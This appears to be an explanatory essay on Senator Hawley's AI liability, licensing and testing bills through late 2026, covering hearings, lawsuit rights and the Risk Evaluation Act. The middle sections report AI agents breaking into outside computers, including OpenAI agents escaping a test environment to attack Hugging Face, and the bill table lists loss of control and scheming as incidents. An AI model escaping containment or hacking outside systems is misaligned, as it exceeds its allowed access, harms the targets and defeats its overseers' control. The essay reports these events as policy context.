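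Hawley's office lists three effects of the AI LEAD Act in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, and none of them involves Section 230. Another Hawley–Durbin bill, the STOP CSAM Act, does address Section 230. It would let victims sue companies that host child sexual abuse material. Users generally upload that material, so without an exception Section 230 would block many of the suits. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the STOP CSAM Act unanimously in June 2025, but the bill was still waiting for floor action when the committee announced the AI LEAD Act in *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies*.

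Hawley had also introduced a bill with Blumenthal that July. It would let people sue under federal law over misuse of their personal data and would bar companies from training AI on copyrighted works without permission, according to his office's *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*. The bill comes closer than S. 1993 did to addressing his 2023 complaint on the Senate floor that AI companies scrape children's photographs from the web.

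Reason argued that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy, much as Cruz had argued about S. 1993. Durbin answered that companies should keep innovating but "do it responsibly". The bill had evidently not become law by October 2026. That month, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security told Eastland, for *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026), that it was still unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm.

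### The hearing on rogue agents

By then Hawley was more concerned with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Several companies had disclosed that their agents had broken into outside computers. In the most discussed case, in the summer of 2026, between 1,000 and 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. S. 1993 would not have helped Hugging Face, because breaking into a computer is not publishing someone else's words.

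Hawley held a hearing on these incidents on September 30, 2026, in the Homeland Security subcommittee he chairs. Sam Altman declined his invitation. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had received the invitation only the Friday before and had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but the statement included no alternative date. By the standard Hawley applied to Schumer's forum, the meetings are a weak substitute for appearing at the hearing, because the public could not hear what OpenAI told the senators.

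Most Republicans on the panel were less interested in liability than Hawley was. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life" and that America had to stay competitive. Joni Ernst of Iowa accepted that people had fears about AI but did not want to "fall behind China". Cruz had made the same argument in 2023, but it was now harder to make on security grounds alone, because Hawley could point to attacks by AI agents on the Commerce and Education Departments. Ashley Moody, also of Florida, asked about incident reporting and harm to children. Among the Democrats, Andy Kim of New Jersey said voluntary commitments would not be enough, and Blumenthal promoted the Risk Evaluation Act, his and Hawley's bill on federal testing.

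Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, gave the testimony that bears most on liability. He said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the OpenAI incident would produce something like a criminal indictment. But an employee has intentions that a prosecutor can prove, whereas nobody at OpenAI told the agents to break in. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires the government to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized.

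Lawyers disagree about how serious this problem is. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the act as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, an AI governance lawyer, thought that only the first company to have such an incident could plead ignorance. That would only partly help a prosecutor, because a company may know that its agents sometimes hack without knowing that one of them is about to enter a particular system.

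Ohm thought civil law was in better shape. He said state tort law could already support lawsuits because common law is flexible enough to fit new situations, and the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive practices. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports that he still suggested Congress add a private right of action to the hacking law, so that victims themselves could sue developers and deployers. The law already allows some civil suits, but they require a violation and so run into the same problem of intent. Ohm also proposed strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for serious physical injuries and deaths.

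### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Hawley next proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which he wrote with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. It would amend the hacking law to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, gives the most detailed account of its terms. Developers would be liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute developers and operators for committing, attempting or conspiring to commit hacking offenses. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

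The standard for developers is the part most likely to cause trouble. When Hawley announced his plans on September 29, Roll Call described liability for reckless design, and recklessness normally means going ahead despite a risk you know about. "Should have known" is a lower standard because it also covers a developer who never noticed the risk. That test is common in negligence suits but is an unusual basis for a federal prison sentence. But after so many disclosed incidents, few leading developers could say they didn't know that agents can hack, so most cases would probably depend on whether their precautions were reasonable.

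That question will be especially hard for open-weight models, which people can run on their own hardware, because an operator might remove sensible safeguards that the developer built in. Giving the developer and the operator separate duties is a reasonable way to handle this. It is more precise than S. 1993, whose only test was whether a company's AI was involved, and much closer to the "focused" liability Cruz said he wanted. Bailey had a different doubt about amending the hacking law for AI, which was that such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

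Reports conflict on whether the senators have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that they had. A day later, LaCasse, relying on Axios, mentioned only plans to introduce it. No committee vote on it is known.

The Trump administration also favors relying on liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that this would work better than new rules, according to Eastland. On October 9 the administration's AI task force warned companies that they "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", but it did not specify the consequences of failing to do so. At Hawley's hearing nine days earlier, the Arizona Democrat Ruben Gallego had complained that the industry had no mandatory reporting of rogue models.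 Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak, a gap Hawley's bills are meant to fill.

### Cruz's objection in 2026

The day before the hearing, Cruz blocked Mark Warner's request for unanimous consent for the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, Warner's safety board bill. He had blocked Hawley's bill the same way. In 2023, Cruz's party was in the minority and he could not schedule a Commerce Committee hearing on S. 1993. He has chaired the committee since January 2025, so he can now schedule hearings on any AI bill that comes to it.

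Warner promised to keep pushing his AI safety bill, but he expected Congress to be away until after the November 3 midterm elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Unless they become law first, Warner's bill and Hawley's liability bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, as S. 1993 did at the end of its own Congress.

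## What would the licensing framework have required, and what became of it?

In the framework they announced in September 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal asked Congress to license the developers of powerful AI models. The framework apparently never became a bill. Two years later the senators proposed the narrower Risk Evaluation Act, under which the Department of Energy would test the largest models. That bill has had no recorded action since it was referred to committee.

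### How Hawley came to favor licenses

Sam Altman made the best-known argument for licensing at the Judiciary subcommittee's public hearing on May 16, 2023. He said he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licenses when necessary. He wanted the burden to fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, not on startups. Hawley objected that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested that Congress just let people sue.

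A few weeks later, Axios' *Senator Hawley enters the AI chat* reported that Hawley was circulating five principles for AI legislation, which also included licensing. People would be able to sue over harm from AI models, and companies would face stiff fines if their models collected sensitive personal data without consent. Hawley also wanted to restrict companies from offering or advertising AI to children, ban imports of AI technology from China, and stop American companies from helping China develop its own. Finally, anyone creating a generative AI model would need a license, a requirement that, read literally, would have covered a student's small image generator as well as GPT-4.

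The subcommittee held two more public hearings relevant to licensing. In July, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, including tests by national security experts in government. His proposal was closer to the senators' 2025 bill than to their 2023 framework. On September 12, Microsoft's Brad Smith, Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog testified. Hartzog warned against half measures such as relying on transparency. Smith called the framework "a strong and positive step", and the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) quotes him with approval.

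The framework was already public by then. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, dates the announcement to September 8. Some accounts give September 7, the date in the file name of the copy on Blumenthal's website. September 8 is the better date, since the senators could easily have finished the document a day before announcing it.

### What a license would have involved

Senator Blumenthal's office published the framework, which is one page long and has five parts. The part on licensing would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or if their models have high-risk uses, such as facial recognition.

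To hold a license, a developer would need to run its own programs for managing risks, testing models before release, controlling the data that goes into them, and reporting serious failures to the oversight body. The body could audit "companies seeking licenses", but that wording doesn't clearly cover companies that already have one, when an audit might matter more.

Hawley and Blumenthal, both former state attorneys general, also wanted Congress to consider letting state attorneys general enforce the rules alongside the new body. That could be valuable if a president appointed regulators with little interest in enforcement. The senators were firmer about the body's staff, who "must" work under strong conflict-of-interest rules. These rules were meant to limit capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, and the "revolving door" of people moving between jobs at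 the regulator and those companies. The body would also report on AI's economic effects, including those on employment.

The biggest gap is that the senators used "register" and "license" almost interchangeably. Registering can mean only filing information, whereas a licensing body can normally reject an applicant. The senators did not say who could refuse or revoke a license, on what grounds, or whether a company could appeal. They also set no capability threshold. They named GPT-4 only as an example, so a developer with a somewhat weaker model could not have known whether it needed a license.

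Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) raised a related problem. They thought the government would have to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could properly license anyone, and suggested starting from a database of past AI incidents. That is sensible advice, but a record of past accidents gives little information about dangers that only a more capable model would create. A licensing body would also need tests for those dangers.

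### The other four parts

The legal accountability section would let the oversight body and injured people sue AI companies. Like S. 1993, it aims to make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI, but it also asks for new rights to sue where existing law is inadequate. The senators also wanted Congress to directly prohibit sexual deepfakes of real people, AI-generated child sexual abuse material and election interference.

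On national security, they proposed export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and countries with grave human rights abuses. The framework omits Hawley's June principle of banning Chinese AI imports.

The transparency section would require developers to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and to give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. Users would have a right to know when they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark deepfakes or label them by some other technical means. The oversight body would keep a public database of models and serious incidents.

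The last part, on consumers and children, would require "safety brakes" on AI in high-risk situations. Microsoft had used that phrase in May 2023 for controls that could stop or slow AI running power grids and other critical infrastructure. In the framework, the phrase means telling people when AI makes a decision about them and letting them ask a human to review it. The senators also wanted to give people control over how AI systems use their personal data. They called for "strict limits" on generative AI involving children but did not specify what those limits would be.

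### Would licensing have protected the big companies?

Hawley called the guests at Schumer's forum monopolists, yet Microsoft praised his framework and OpenAI's chief executive had asked for licensing. This did not surprise critics of licensing. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in June 2023 that licensing would concentrate the market further. The reason is mostly cost. Microsoft can spread the expense of lawyers, auditors and test teams over a very large business, while a startup has to pay for them before it has customers. A slow licensing decision would also hurt a startup more, because the startup may run out of money while waiting.

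The framework's safeguards would not make it cheaper for Microsoft's competitors to apply for a license and enter the market. Conflict-of-interest rules might stop a regulator from favoring Microsoft, and the public database and researchers' access to data would help outsiders check the large companies. But the senators included no exemption for small companies, no limit on fees and no deadline for decisions.

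The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favored licensing, offered a partial answer: legislation should include specific criteria for high-risk models and a "fast-track" form for those that clearly pose no catastrophic risk, such as systems for fraud detection or forecasting demand. That would spare many small companies, though not a startup trying to compete with GPT-4. The group thought risk management had to be mandatory for companies of any size, because even leading developers struggle to predict what their next model will be able to do.

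The objection is weaker for models like GPT-4 than for facial recognition. Training a model like GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so a company that could afford it could probably afford an application too, and computing power was the larger barrier to entry. But a small company can build a facial recognition system cheaply, and the same paperwork could be enough to keep it out of the market. That gave the companies Hawley attacked a plausible reason to like the framework. Hawley and Blumenthal could have reduced this problem with a threshold for general-purpose models and simpler duties for specialized ones.

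That doesn't show that they wrote it or that it would have helped them overall. IBM opposed licensing. A licensed company could also still have been sued, and Hawley had originally preferred lawsuits to an agency.

### The separate bills that followed

According to Inside Privacy, Blumenthal told the news site CTInsider that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023. CSET also cited news reports that a bill would follow. No bill containing the whole framework is known. In June 2026, Hawley's office listed his AI legislation alongside his *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026). None of the six bills listed would create a licensing body. The list may be incomplete, but an office advertising his record is unlikely to have left out something so large.

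Some of the framework's aims went into narrower bills. On September 12, 2023, the day of Smith's hearing, Hawley joined Amy Klobuchar and two other senators in introducing the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. The bill would have banned materially deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of federal candidates in political advertising, with exceptions for satire and news reporting. The Senate Rules Committee approved it in May 2024, but it did not become law. Hawley's later liability bills, including the AI LEAD Act, took up the framework's provisions on lawsuits.

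The GUARD Act, the successor to the framework's part on children, has advanced furthest. It would ban companies from offering AI companions to minors and make all chatbots disclose that they are not human or licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to harm themselves, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) from Hawley's office. The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026. In June, Hawley blamed technology companies for pressure against a floor vote. Civil liberties and privacy groups also object to the bill because they consider its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

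### What the Risk Evaluation Act changed

On September 29, 2025, the senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which again focused on the most powerful models. It would replace the independent body in their earlier proposal with the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories have supercomputers and long experience with classified research. The department would have 90 days to set up a testing program.

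| | 2023 framework | Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models such as GPT-4, and models for high-risk uses | Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who tests | The developer | The Department of Energy, with independent assessors where feasible |
| Condition for release | Unclear: registration or a license | Taking part in the program and supplying what the department requests |
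| Penalty | Not specified | At least $1 million a day |
| Incidents | Developers report them, but the term has no definition | Loss of control, weaponization, threats to infrastructure, scheming and others |
| Suits by injured people | Yes | No |
| Information for the public | Disclosures and a public database | No requirement |
| End date | None | Seven years after enactment, unless Congress renews the program |

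Whether the bill amounts to licensing depends on what a developer must do before release. A developer must take part in the department's testing and hand over material on request, which can include the model's code, training data and weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The department would then test the model and write a report. The bill sets no pass mark and would not let the department forbid a release because the results were alarming. Reason (2025) overstates this in describing the bill as requiring the department's "testing and approval". MacKenzie, in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, is more accurate in saying that developers could not deploy new models until they complied with the bill's requirements. MacKenzie's organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, supports the bill.

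In practice the department might still be able to block a model by repeatedly asking for information, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing a test. The blog Chemical Facility Security News, in *Review* (2025), called this a "de facto regulatory scheme" and noted that the bill provides no new funding. An understaffed program could delay a release unintentionally.

Licensing remains as something for Congress to consider later. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommended licensing requirements, and update it every year. It would also have to propose ways to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if that seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The department would only be presenting nationalization as an option, and Congress would have to pass another law to use it.

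The list of incidents is much more concrete than anything in the framework, but its definition of "loss of control" is too loose. It covers an AI system that "behaves contrary to its instruction" even if nobody is harmed, so a chatbot that ignores a word limit would technically count. This matters less than it would in a criminal law, because the department would be collecting data on incidents, not punishing anyone for them.

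The computing threshold improves on the framework in one respect, because small developers could tell that the bill did not apply to them. This largely answers the complaint about protecting big companies. But the threshold also excludes most facial recognition systems, which need far less computing power, and it could miss dangerous general-purpose models. The Center for AI Policy had warned in 2023 that thresholds must adapt as training methods become more efficient. The bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, and Congress would probably move too slowly to keep up with changes in training methods.

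The bill is also weaker on public scrutiny. Senator Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), promised "real transparency", but that means transparency to the government. Much of the testing would be classified, and the reports would go to developers and Congress. There are good reasons to keep instructions for defeating a model's safeguards secret, but the senators could still have required a public summary, particularly given Hawley's complaints about Schumer's closed-door forum.

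A ban on releasing untested models would not have stopped the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they escaped during testing. The duty to take part in the program also covers developers who have only taken steps to begin training, so the department could have asked to examine the model earlier, but the bill would not have required it to. At Hawley's September 30 hearing, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, recommended mandatory evaluations during development and internal use, Roll Call reported. Amending the bill to require such evaluations would make it considerably more useful.

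### The request for a vote

In September 2026 Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the bill. They cited the recent hacking by AI agents and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just gone public with fears about their own products, which gave the senators their best opening in a year. Hawley said the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it" (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). The bill goes further than that description suggests, with a minimum fine of $1 million a day.

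House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump opposed new regulation in general. Johnson said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and that America would lose its edge over China if Congress imposed a moratorium. That was a poor argument against the Risk Evaluation Act, which contains no moratorium, although testing could delay individual models. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had tremendous power over these companies. But general powers to regulate or prosecute a company don't guarantee that anyone will test its models before release.

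The bill also had competition. Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Klobuchar were working on a different AI bill with help from Ted Cruz, whose Commerce Committee has the Risk Evaluation Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes another draft by Senate negotiators, which would let the government block unsafe models, as Hawley's bill would not, but would also override state AI laws. Hawley has opposed efforts to block state AI rules, so he might have found that trade hard to accept. None of these efforts had a clear path to a vote. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators in both parties expected no action, and *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the wider bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29.

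LegisLetter's bill tracker page *S. 2938* lists the September 2025 referral to the Commerce Committee as the last action, and no later vote is known. After the Republicans' midterm losses, Hawley urged his colleagues to legislate before they lost their Senate majority. His plans included a moratorium on data centers, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). If the Risk Evaluation Act lapses with Hawley's other bills in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Cruz will then no longer control the Commerce Committee. Its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, told the Senate in September that she wanted strong federal standards and independent testing, so a new version should at least have a better chance of a hearing.
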